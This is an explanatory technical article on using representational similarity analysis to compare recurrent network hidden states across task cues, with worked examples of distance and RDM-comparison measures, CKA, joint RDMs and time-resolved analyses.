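# Representational similarity analysis of recurrent network hidden states across task conditions

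## What does it mean to compare a recurrent network's hidden states across tasks?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. One network can learn several tasks, which may require it to use the same input in different ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the activity that a set of inputs evokes in one setting with the activity that the same inputs evoke in another. In a network that switches tasks, RSA measures how much the hidden states, or the distances among them, stay the same across tasks. Researchers use this measurement as evidence about what the network has learned, particularly whether it encodes its inputs the same way for every task or differently for each.

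### The hidden state and the task cue

In symbols, a recurrent network follows the rule

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that input, and F is a function whose settings come from training. Each number in h_t is the activation of one unit, so a network of 256 units has a hidden state of 256 numbers. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built the simplest version by copying the activations of the hidden units into a set of "context units", which fed them back alongside the next input. Hupkes and colleagues (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, write the rule for such a network as

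h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here W holds the weights from the input to the units, U the weights between units, and b a constant offset for each unit. The function tanh maps every result into the range between −1 and 1. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output, usually by a weighted sum: z_t = W_out h_t + b_out. Because the readout uses only the hidden state, h_t must contain anything about earlier inputs that still matters to the output.

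Suppose a tilted line briefly appears, then vanishes. In one task, the network must output the exact tilt after a delay. In the other, it only has to sort the line into a category, such as tilted by less than 45 degrees or by more. Shao, Zhang and Yu (2025) gave a similar pair of tasks to people and to recurrent networks in *Stimulus representation in human frontal cortex supports flexible control in working memory*. The line is the same in both task conditions, but an extra input, the task cue, indicates which task to perform. In the networks of Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, the input has 20 numbers: one that signals when to respond, four for the stimulus, and 15 for the cue. One of the cue numbers is 1 and the rest are 0 throughout the trial.

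Switching the task changes a constant offset but none of the network's weights. The input x_t consists of a stimulus part s_t and a cue part c, so W x_t = W_s s_t + W_c c. Because c contains a single 1, W_c c is one column of W_c, and it is the same at every step. Changing the cue selects a different column. The effect on the hidden state can still be large because the new offset passes through tanh and then back through U at each step, so the same stimulus sequence can lead to quite different states in the two tasks.

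### Why researchers look at activity

The hidden states are the natural place to look for what happens to the line in each task. The weights are identical in the two tasks, so comparing them reveals no difference. The outputs are too coarse, because in the category task lines at 20 and 30 degrees get the same answer whether or not the hidden state preserves their exact tilt.

Researchers have compared hidden states since the first simple recurrent networks. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a network to predict the next element in strings from an artificial grammar. They then grouped its hidden states by similarity and found that the states encoded information about the entire path through the grammar so far, when that path was relevant to the prediction. Elman described the memory in his networks as "highly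 task and stimulus-dependent". We should therefore expect hidden states to differ somewhat between tasks, and a comparison is useful for showing how much they differ and in what way.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that a researcher may show about how a neural response relates to a feature such as tilt. The response may carry information about the feature (sensitivity), vary with little else (specificity), or keep its relation to the feature when other things change (invariance). Later stages of processing may also use the response (functionality). The paper counts task context among the things that can change, so comparing hidden states across tasks mainly tests invariance. The comparison cannot by itself establish that the readout uses the information.

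### From matching units to matching distances

Hidden states from two separate networks can't be compared unit by unit, even if the networks have the same size and skill, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Suppose a permutation matrix P reorders the units of any trained network of the kind above, and the weights move with them. The new weights are PW, PUPᵀ and Pb, with W_outPᵀ for the readout. Since tanh acts on each unit separately, every new hidden state is P h_t, the old one in a different order, and the output does not change. There is no reason to expect two networks from different seeds (a seed is one random initialisation and training run) to share a numbering, or even to distribute the computation among their units in the same way.

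Psychologists had met a similar difficulty in studying minds. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that they should look for a likeness between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, not between an object and its own representation. A person's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to their representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard called this likeness between relations second-order isomorphism.

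Philosophers argued over the same point in the 1990s, as Dujmović and colleagues recount in the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. Paul Churchland proposed comparing two people's representations by their positions in a space of neural activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same number of neurons or the same wiring, so there is no common space in which to compare positions. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell responded by comparing how each network arranged the same items relative to one another. They found similar arrangements in networks with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units. Fodor and Lepore remained unconvinced because identical arrangements can have different contents. One mind might place a dog at "small, medium" on axes of size and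 speed, while another might place it at the same position on axes of usefulness and furriness. Dujmović and colleagues think this objection also applies to RSA.

RSA took its present form in 2008, when Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini published *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to relate measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour and computational models. The obstacle was again that nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron, or to which voxel (a small cube of tissue) in a brain scan. They proposed computing a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for each system and comparing these matrices instead of the activity patterns. An RDM has one row and one column for each input, and each cell holds the distance between the responses to two inputs. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats each unit as one axis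 of a space, so that each response is a point. The arrangement of these points is the stimulus geometry. The RDM lists the distances between the points, and so records which inputs the system represents similarly and which it represents differently.

In a companion study, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) used the same 92 pictures with both species. Each picture gave a pattern over 674 single neurons from two monkeys, and a pattern over 316 voxels in each of four people. The monkey and human patterns cannot be subtracted from each other because they differ in length. But each species yields a 92-by-92 table comparing the pictures in pairs, with 4,186 distinct pairs, and the two tables can be compared cell by cell. The tables matched closely. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed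 separate clusters, and the finer similarities within each category also agreed.

### Two correlations under one name

A report that "the correlation fell when the task changed" can refer to either pattern correlation or RDM correlation. Pattern correlation is the correlation, across units, between the hidden states that one input evokes in two task conditions. It shows whether the same units are active for the 30-degree line in the memory task and in the category task. RDM correlation is the correlation between the corresponding entries of two RDMs, one for each task. It shows whether pairs of lines whose hidden states are far apart in one task also have hidden states that are far apart in the other.

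The two can disagree completely. The table gives invented activations for a four-unit network that stores the exact tilt in both tasks, but in different units.

| Line | Memory task | Category task | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | (4, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 2) | −0.82 |
| 30° | (3, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 3) | −1.00 |
| 50° | (1, 5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 5) | −0.53 |

The hidden-state patterns are uncorrelated across the two tasks. But the Euclidean distances between the hidden states for the lines are the same in both (about 1.4 between 20° and 30°, 2.8 between 30° and 50°, and 4.2 between 20° and 50°), so the RDM correlation is exactly 1.

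Pattern correlations can also be high when the RDM correlation is negative. In this example, the third and fourth units fire at 40 and 20 for every line in both tasks, and the other units start with their values from the memory-task column. The category task then swaps the responses to the 30° and 50° lines. The constant activity dominates the patterns, so every pattern correlation is above 0.99. But the swap makes the nearest pair of lines the farthest and vice versa, and the RDM correlation is −1.

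The measures also have different requirements. Pattern correlation needs matched units, which in practice confines it to a single network, though it can be computed from one input. RDM correlation needs several inputs, the same in both conditions, but the units don't have to match. For example, *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well on easier ones?* (2020) ran 2,000 sentences through separately trained recurrent networks. If X is the table of hidden states, with a row for each sentence and a column for each of the network's N units, then the table of similarities XXᵀ is 2,000 by 2,000 for any N, so networks of different sizes can be compared.

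### Three ways to set up the comparison

The most direct design uses one trained network and switches the cue. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks with identical stimuli, where the correct response was in the direction of the stimulus for one task and in the opposite direction for the other. They also trained networks on 15 tasks at once, a set that the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since adopted as a test case. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* uses the same design with 20 networks, each of which learned five kinds of economic decision. Because the units, weights and stimuli stay fixed, both correlations can be computed, and the cue is the only systematic difference between conditions.

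It also permits a larger RDM that covers both tasks together. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022), networks learned two tasks on the same 25 stimuli, giving 50 combinations of stimulus and task that a single RDM can hold. Its cross-task cells, such as the distance between one stimulus in the first task and another in the second, depend on matched units, as pattern correlation does.

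*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) reports the cue-switching experiment on people. The study showed 17 participants the same objects under four cued tasks, and found that the task affected object representations late and had limited impact on their overall pattern. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, most such studies report fairly small changes in higher visual cortex, while early visual cortex may show strong ones.

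In another design, researchers record one network's hidden states, train it further on a new task, and present the same inputs again. Training adjusts the existing weights in small steps, so unit 17 before training still corresponds to unit 17 afterward, and both correlations remain possible. The results are harder to interpret than with a switched cue, because the weights have changed and some of that change might also have occurred with further training on the old task.

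The last design compares separate networks that learned separate tasks. Only RDM correlation is possible here, unless some extra procedure matches the units. Most early examples use image-recognition networks without recurrence. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics of Human Visual Object Recognition*, trained one network to classify objects and another to classify scenes, and compared the RDMs of each with those of human brains. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, correlated the RDMs of networks trained for different visual tasks and used the correlations as a measure of how closely the tasks are related. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to networks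 trained with different reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Separately trained networks differ somewhat because of their random seeds, even when they learn the same task. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to report one feature of a picture, such as its texture, and compared them by RSA. Networks trained on the same task were much more alike than networks trained on different tasks, and a trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network trained on another task. Yet two networks that had both learned the texture task reached an average similarity of only 0.408. Measured against that baseline, a cross-task RDM correlation of 0.35 would be a drop of about 0.06, rather than the 0.65 obtained by comparing it with a perfect score of 1. The quantity of interest is therefore the correlation drop, which is how far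 a cross-task correlation, of patterns or of RDMs, falls below its within-task value.

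## How is the comparison computed?

An RDM correlation depends on one formula for the distance between two hidden states and another for the agreement between two tables of distances. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, calls these the inner and outer functions of RSA. Researchers can choose the two functions independently, so RSA is a family of calculations. The result also depends on which inputs they present and which of the network's numbers they record.

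### Recording the hidden states

The researcher first picks M inputs that are valid in both tasks and presents each one under both task cues. Everything except the cue should match, including stimulus timing, the starting state h_0 and any earlier inputs. The matching must be stricter in a recurrent network because h_t depends on the whole sequence up to step t. For example, if the category task usually has a longer delay, hidden states at the end of the delay will differ between the tasks partly because the network has run for longer.

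The weights must stay fixed during recording, because further learning would itself change the activity. Shao and colleagues froze all the weights of their trained networks before running new trials. For analyses that trained classifiers to decode the stimulus from the activity, they also set the networks' internal noise to zero and ran 900 trials per condition.

The recorded hidden states form an array with five indices, H[task, input, trial, time, unit]. For example, two tasks, four inputs, ten trials, 50 time steps and 256 units give about a million numbers. Selecting one task and one time step, then averaging over trials, gives a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit. The formulas below start from these matrices, and repeating them at every time step can show how the comparison changes during a trial.

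It isn't always obvious which numbers to record. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state m_t and an output h_t:

m_t = f_t ⊙ m_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(m_t)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The vector g_t holds candidate new content, and the gates f_t, i_t and o_t, with values between 0 and 1, control how much the network keeps, adds and outputs. The network computes the gates from its current input and previous output, so they can depend on the task cue. If the cue for the category task closes the output gates of the units that store a line's exact tilt, the tilt remains in the cell state m_t but disappears from the output h_t. RDMs of the cell states could then agree across the two tasks while RDMs of the outputs disagree. Both results would be correct, because the cell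 state holds what the network has stored and the output is what reaches the readout at that moment.

The networks of Shao and colleagues also store information in their connections, which strengthen or weaken briefly after use even when the trained weights are frozen. A recording of unit activity does not capture anything stored this way.

Researchers must also decide whether to record the units' total inputs, before the nonlinearity, or the hidden state h_t, after it. The total inputs are W_s s_t + W_c c + U h_(t−1) + b, where s_t is the stimulus and c the cue. When the stimulus first appears, the previous state is the same for every stimulus in a task, so subtracting the total inputs for two stimuli leaves only W_s(s_i − s_j), which is identical in both tasks. Euclidean RDMs of the total inputs are therefore identical at that step, whatever the network has learned. RDMs of the hidden states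 need not match, because the cue may have pushed some units into the flat part of the tanh curve, where even total inputs as different as 3 and 6 give similar activations (0.995 and almost exactly 1).

A network without noise produces the same hidden states whenever it receives the same sequence, so one trial per input sequence is enough. If there is noise, or if trials differ in timing or in earlier inputs, the researcher can average the states across trials before computing distances, which reduces the noise. Keeping the trials separate instead allows cross-validated distances (explained below) and estimates of reliability.

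The result also depends on whether states are averaged over time before or after computing distances. Suppose one input evokes the pattern p at one step and −p at the next, while another input evokes −p and then p. Averaging the states first gives zero for both inputs, so the distance between them is zero, although the two states are far apart at both steps. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by computing distances at each time point and then averaging them over the delay.

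### Four inputs and eight units

A small invented network shows how the formulas behave. It receives four inputs with two features, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1. The inputs are ++, +−, −+ and −−, with the value of a written first. The network has eight units in four pairs, and each pair defines one direction in the space of hidden states:

u = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

v = (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

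w = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0)

z = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1)

These directions are orthogonal, since no two of them share an active unit. In task A the network stores both features:

h = a u + b v

The input ++ gives the hidden state (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and +− gives (1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The last four units stay at zero, which leaves w and z free for a different code in task B.

The states for ++ and +− differ by 2v, which is 2 in one unit and −2 in another, so the squared distance between them is 4 + 4 = 8. Inputs that differ in both features are 16 apart. The full RDM for task A is:

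| | ++ | +− | −+ | −− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ++ | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| +− | 8 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| −+ | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| −− | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The four states form the corners of a square, and the states for inputs that share neither feature are at opposite corners. The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so we need only the M(M−1)/2 = 6 entries above the diagonal. Row by row, these are 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8.

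### Distances between hidden states

Squared Euclidean distance is one of several options. In the next table, x and y are the hidden states for two inputs, x·y is the sum of the products of their entries, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and r is Pearson's correlation across units. The superscripts (1) and (2) mark two independent measurements.

| Distance | Formula | What leaves it unchanged | Values in task A |
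|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | Σ_k (x_k − y_k)² | Adding one vector to every state; rotating all states together | 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8 |
| Euclidean | Square root of the above | The same | 2.83, 2.83, 4, 4, 2.83, 2.83 |
| Cosine | 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) | Multiplying any one state by a positive number; rotating all states about zero | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Correlation | 1 − r(x, y) | Multiplying any one state by a positive number; adding a constant to all units of any one state | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
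| Cross-validated | Σ_k (x_k⁽¹⁾ − y_k⁽¹⁾)(x_k⁽²⁾ − y_k⁽²⁾) | The same as squared Euclidean, and on average independent noise | 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8 |

Cosine and correlation distance are equal here because every hidden state in the example has a mean of zero across units. In general, correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each state's mean. It also equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the mean-subtracted states after each is scaled to length 1.

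The choice of distance measure matters because a task cue often shifts all the hidden states together. This shift doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change cosine and correlation distances. For instance, adding u to all four states produces a correlation-distance RDM that correlates only 0.45 with the original. A researcher could therefore report a large drop in RDM correlation using correlation distance but find none using Euclidean distance.

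Correlation distance can also exaggerate small differences. The states (0.01, −0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.01, −0.01) are only 0.02 apart in Euclidean distance, but their correlation distance is 1, the same as if both were a hundred times larger. If an input barely activates the network in one task, its row of the RDM may be mostly amplified noise.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes RSA with correlation distance as invariant to orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections). Euclidean and cosine distance have this invariance, but correlation distance generally does not, because subtracting the mean over units removes the component of each state along the direction in which all units change equally. For example, the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation distance of 1.5.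 Reversing the sign of the second unit in every state, which is a reflection, reduces this distance to 0.5 but leaves the Euclidean distance at 1.41.

Separately trained tanh networks can differ in the signs of their units. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and its connections to the rest of the network reverses the sign of its activity without changing the network's output. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different correlation-distance RDMs. Comparisons of a single network across cues avoid this problem because its units keep their signs.

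Noise tends to increase Euclidean distances. If each of N units has independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds 2Nσ² on average to the squared distance between two states measured once each. Equal noise on all inputs adds the same constant to every entry on average, which does not affect the Pearson correlation between RDMs. Unequal noise is more harmful. Suppose the state for ++ in the example varies from trial to trial with variance 1 in every unit, while the other three states do not vary. The three distances that involve ++ each gain 8 on average, and the RDM becomes 16, 16, 24, 16, 8, 8. Its Pearson correlation with the true RDM is 0.69, although the average hidden states have not changed.

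*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that an ordinary distance between two identical patterns comes out positive whenever there is noise. Cross-validated distance removes this bias by multiplying the difference between two states in one set of trials by the same difference measured in another set. Real differences recur in both sets, while independent noise averages out. The "crossnobis" distance, a version from brain imaging, also weights the units by the inverse of their noise covariance, so noisy or redundant units count for less. According to the same paper, crossnobis estimates for identical patterns fall symmetrically around zero.

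Some cross-validated estimates are therefore negative, which a true distance cannot be. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader word "dissimilarity" to allow for such values. Replacing them with zeros would bring back the upward bias, so the researcher should keep them. In a noiseless network with repeated identical trials, the two measurements are the same and the formula reduces to squared Euclidean distance.

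### Comparing two RDMs

Let d_1, …, d_n be the distinct entries of the RDM for task A and e_1, …, e_n the corresponding entries for task B, with n = M(M−1)/2. Their Pearson correlation is

r = Σ_k (d_k − d̄)(e_k − ē) / √[Σ_k (d_k − d̄)² · Σ_k (e_k − ē)²]

where d̄ and ē are the means. The result does not change if one RDM is a multiple of the other or has a constant added to it. *Representational models* justifies removing the scale on the ground that the overall size of measured distances varies between people, for reasons such as head movement and signal strength. In a network the scale may be informative, because a cue that halves all the distances has changed the network's activity. RDM correlation will miss that change, so it is worth reporting the mean distance in each task as well.

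Spearman's correlation replaces each entry by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. It depends only on the order of the distances, so squaring them all doesn't change the result. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* used Spearman's correlation with correlation distance for 20 networks and 500 images, which gives 124,750 distances per network. According to *Representational models*, using ranks is the most cautious choice, but it is less sensitive to some real differences.

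Kendall's τ also uses only the order. It considers every pair of entries, such as d_1 and d_2, and checks whether e_1 and e_2 fall in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order,

τ_a = (C − D) / [n(n−1)/2]

Kendall's τ_a counts tied pairs as neither concordant nor discordant, which can produce surprisingly low scores. The six entries of the task A RDM form 15 pairs, seven of which are tied. Comparing that RDM with itself therefore gives a τ_a of only 8/15, or 0.53. A variant called τ_b corrects for ties and gives 1.

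The uncorrected score, τ_a, is useful for judging theoretical RDMs that contain many equal distances, such as one that assigns 0 within a category and 1 between categories. Spearman's correlation and τ_b tend to favour these RDMs over ones that predict a full ordering. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* reports a simulation in which τ_a correctly identified the model that had generated the data.

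The comparison should exclude the diagonal of each RDM, whichever formula is used. The zeros on every RDM's diagonal can make the correlation deceptively high, so *NeuroRA*, a software package for these analyses, removes the diagonal and keeps one triangle of the matrix.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) comes from machine learning and looks like a different method, since it starts from similarities. Let X_A and X_B hold the hidden states for the two tasks, after subtracting each unit's mean over the inputs. Linear CKA is then

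CKA = ‖X_Aᵀ X_B‖² / (‖X_Aᵀ X_A‖ ‖X_Bᵀ X_B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Adding a vector to every state, rotating the states or multiplying them all by one positive number leaves the score unchanged. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) applied this formula to recurrent networks trained on three tasks, and the scores grouped the networks by architecture.

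Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows how close the two methods are. Let K be the table of products K_ij = x_i·x_j between hidden states. The squared Euclidean distances are then

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

Double centring subtracts the mean of each row and each column from a table and adds back the overall mean. This cancels K_ii, which is constant along each row, and K_jj, which is constant along each column, so the double-centred D is −2 times the double-centred K. The factor of −2 appears in both tables being compared, so it doesn't change their cosine similarity, which is the sum of products of corresponding entries divided by the product of the tables' lengths. Linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double centring and cosine similarity.

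Without the centring, the scores can differ greatly. Suppose three inputs produce states at −1, 1 and 0 along a line in task A, and at 1, 1 and −2 in task B. The squared distances between pairs of states are 4, 1 and 1 in task A, and 0, 9 and 9 in task B.

| Comparison of the two RDMs | Score |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −1 |
| Spearman correlation | −1 |
| Kendall's τ_a | −0.67 |
| Cosine similarity, uncentred | 0.33 |
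| Linear CKA | 0 |

The Pearson correlation is −1 because the pair of inputs farthest apart in task A is the closest pair in task B. CKA is 0, its minimum, because the two sets of positions are uncorrelated. The uncentred cosine is positive only because distances are never negative, and Williams notes that for three points in a plane it cannot fall below 1/3. He sees this inflation as a reason to centre but leaves open whether centring is always desirable. If we wrongly included both triangles and the diagonal, the Pearson correlation would rise from −1 to −0.2.

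The choice of comparison measure often matters less with large sets of natural inputs. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured how similarly different people's brains respond to scenes, region by region. Replacing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's gave regional scores that correlated 0.99 with the originals. Scores from linear CKA correlated 0.91 with the originals, and were higher in one part of the visual system and lower in early visual cortex.

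Wu and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could separate families of image networks that differed in architecture or training. Within-family and between-family similarity differed by 3.95 standard deviations for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA. These results are limited evidence that the measures would be reliable in a task-switching experiment with only a few inputs, where two or three distances can determine the score.

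Reproducing a similarity score requires more than the method's name, since Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) counted at least 12 variants of CKA alone. A report of an RDM correlation should give both the distance and the comparison formula. A drop in correlation from within-task to cross-task comparisons is meaningful only if both values use the same distance and formula.

### One RDM for both tasks

When the units match, the researcher can put the hidden states from both tasks into a single RDM with 2M rows and columns:

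| | Inputs in task A | Inputs in task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs in task A** | Distances within task A | Distances between tasks |
| **Inputs in task B** | Distances between tasks | Distances within task B |

With four inputs, this joint RDM has 28 distinct entries: six within task A, six within task B and 16 between the tasks. RDM correlation compares the two within-task blocks and does not use the other 16 entries.

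Pattern correlation comes from the cross-task block. Each entry on that block's diagonal is the distance between the two hidden states that one input evokes under the two cues. With correlation distance, this entry equals 1 minus the pattern correlation. Activity common to all inputs raises the correlations between different inputs as well, so the diagonal distances are evidence that the network represents a particular input similarly in both tasks only if they are smaller than the other distances in the block.

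*Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using recordings from neurons in two people with paralysis. The participants either intended or watched the same 12 hand actions, and the study computed similarities within each condition and across the two. In the superior parietal lobule, a region towards the top and back of the brain, an action's similarity to itself across conditions exceeded its similarity to other actions by 0.22 in one participant and 0.10 in the other. Within the intention condition, the differences were 0.35 and 0.20. One motor cortex site showed a clear difference of 0.25 for intended actions but no significant difference across conditions.

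The joint RDM also shows which rows the researcher treats as equivalent. These are usually the rows for the same physical input. When Shao and colleagues compared their networks with human brains, they sorted the rows by orientation in one analysis and by category in another, which lined up orientations that had the same role under different categorisation rules. Sorting by orientation favours finding a shared code for the stimulus, while sorting by category favours finding one for the decision.

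### Regression on model RDMs

Researchers use regression to identify which features of the inputs account for the distances, because a single correlation is not enough to do so. They construct model RDMs, each containing the distances that a hypothetical code would produce, and fit a weighted sum of them to the measured RDM.

In the worked example, one model RDM could hold a 1 for each pair of inputs that differ in feature a and a 0 for every other pair, giving 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The corresponding model for feature b is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The squared distances, 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8, are exactly eight times the sum of the two models, so the regression gives each feature a weight of 8, with an intercept of 0. The fit is exact because squared Euclidean distances add across orthogonal directions. Unsquared distances don't add this way, so the same regression gives weights of 1.17 and an intercept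 of 1.66, even though the hidden states are identical.

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* applied regression to a joint RDM. The network was feedforward, with 100 hidden units, so each input produced one activity vector instead of a sequence of hidden states. Each input combined a task cue with an image of a blurred spot at one of five horizontal and five vertical positions. Only the horizontal position mattered in one task, and only the vertical position in the other. The RDM contained the Euclidean distances between the activity vectors for the 50 combinations of position and task. It had 1,225 distinct entries, with 300 within each task and 625 between tasks.

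The study built three model RDMs from coordinates, with x and y running from −2 to 2 and the task t equal to 0 or 1:

- In the grid model, the network keeps t, x and y, and so represents both positions in both tasks.
- In the orthogonal model, it keeps t and only the position that matters for the current task, with x and y on perpendicular axes.
- In the diagonal model, it keeps t and a single combined position, (x + y)/√2, in both tasks.

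The models predict different distances for some pairs. Two spots at the same horizontal position but opposite vertical extremes are 4 apart in the grid model and always 2.83 apart in the diagonal model. In the orthogonal model, they are 0 apart when only horizontal position matters. The representations of the spot at x = 2, y = 2 under the two cues are 1 apart in the grid and diagonal models but 3 apart in the orthogonal model.

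For each of 50 training runs, the study took the lower triangle of every RDM, rescaled its entries to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fitted

RDM_hidden = β_0 + β_1 RDM_grid + β_2 RDM_orth + β_3 RDM_diag

The networks received a task cue that partly carried over from previous trials. The orthogonal model fitted best when they learned one task and then the other, with an extra learning rule that strengthened links between the cue and relevant units. The diagonal model fitted best when the two tasks alternated at random during training. The diagonal code works for spots that require the same response in both tasks and fails for many of the others. An RDM correlation between the tasks would have been a poor way to detect this difference, because it does not use the cross-task distances or identify the position that the network keeps.

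Rescaling the RDMs removes their overall size, so the weights show only the relative contributions of the models. All three models also place the tasks one unit apart, compared with up to four units between positions on one axis, and a trained network may not keep this ratio. Adding a fourth model RDM, with 0 within a task and 1 between tasks, would let the fit adjust the gap between tasks. Because the models overlap, each weight also depends on which other models are in the regression. If the network also encoded the correct response, and no model RDM covered it, some of that structure could raise the weight of whichever model resembled it.

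## How is it carried out over time steps, layers and positions?

The formulas so far compare two tables of hidden states, one for each task. A recurrent network produces such a table at every time step and in every layer, and often at every position if it processes images. Researchers can compare these tables one at a time, compare each with every other, or combine them before comparing. The same recording can give a correlation of 1 or 0, depending on which method they choose.

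### One RDM per time step

The simplest approach repeats the calculation at each time step. At step t, the hidden states give one RDM for task A and another for task B, and plotting the correlation between the two against t gives a curve. Pattern correlations, averaged over inputs, give a second curve. Cichy and colleagues similarly computed one RDM for each millisecond of magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields. Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019) call such a series an "RDM movie" in *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment*.

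Suppose the task cue is on from the first step and the stimulus appears at step 10. Until then all trials of a task are identical, so in a noise-free network every distance between them is zero and the RDM correlation is undefined. The pattern correlation is defined before step 10, but it measures only the effect of the cue. If it is already low then, a low value after the stimulus appears is little evidence of how the network encodes the stimulus.

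An RDM correlation that is low from step 10 onward suggests that the cue alters even the first response to the stimulus. A gradual fall during the delay suggests that the recurrent connections process the stimulus differently in the two tasks. But noise can also produce a gradual fall, because if the memory fades, the distances shrink until noise dominates them, and the correlation falls even between two sets of trials from the same task. It is therefore best to plot within-task reliability at every step as well. The correlation drop at step t is the gap between the within-task and between-task curves.

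### When the cue comes after the input

A late cue makes the curve easier to interpret. Suppose both tasks start from the same state h_0 and present the same stimulus, and the cue inputs stay at zero until step c. In a noise-free network, each state h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t) depends only on the previous state and the current input, so the hidden states are identical in both tasks through step c − 1. The pattern correlation must therefore be exactly 1 until the cue, as must the RDM correlation wherever it is defined. A lower value would indicate a mistake, such as activity left over from the previous trial.

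Even if the network is noisy, its hidden states before the cue have the same distribution in both tasks. The cross-task correlation over those steps therefore estimates within-task reliability and provides a baseline. Reliability may change after the cue, so later steps need their own estimate.

In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) gave each of 30 noisy recurrent networks two colours, one at each of two locations, to hold for seven steps. A cue then indicated which colour to report after a second delay. Before the cue, the hidden states for the two locations' colours lay in roughly perpendicular planes. After the cue, the planes for cued colours from the two locations were nearly parallel, with matching colours aligned.

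The networks also retained information about the uncued colour. Linear classifiers distinguished pairs of uncued colours with 98% accuracy, even though the hidden states for those colours spanned an area of only 45 (in arbitrary units), compared with 1,294 for the cued colours. An RDM correlation would not detect a compression that shrank all the distances by the same factor.

Networks trained with fewer than three steps between cue and response did not significantly realign the colours, while networks trained with longer delays did. How the curve changes after the cue may therefore depend on how long the network has to hold its answer.

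Changing a trained network's delay to match another task can also make the network much less accurate. Networks always trained with the same delay made an average error of 16 degrees on the colour wheel at that delay, but more than 80 degrees at other delays, close to the 90 degrees expected from random answers. Hidden states recorded at an unfamiliar delay would therefore come from a network that could barely do the task. Training with variable delays reduced the errors at new delay lengths to between 19 and 36 degrees.

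### Comparing every step with every other

A time-by-time matrix compares all pairs of steps. Its entry in row s and column t is the correlation between the hidden states at step s in task A and those at step t in task B. Fifty steps give 2,500 entries, and the main diagonal holds the matched-step curve. If researchers compare a task with itself, a square block of high values means the activity pattern is stable over those steps, and a narrow ridge along the diagonal means it keeps changing.

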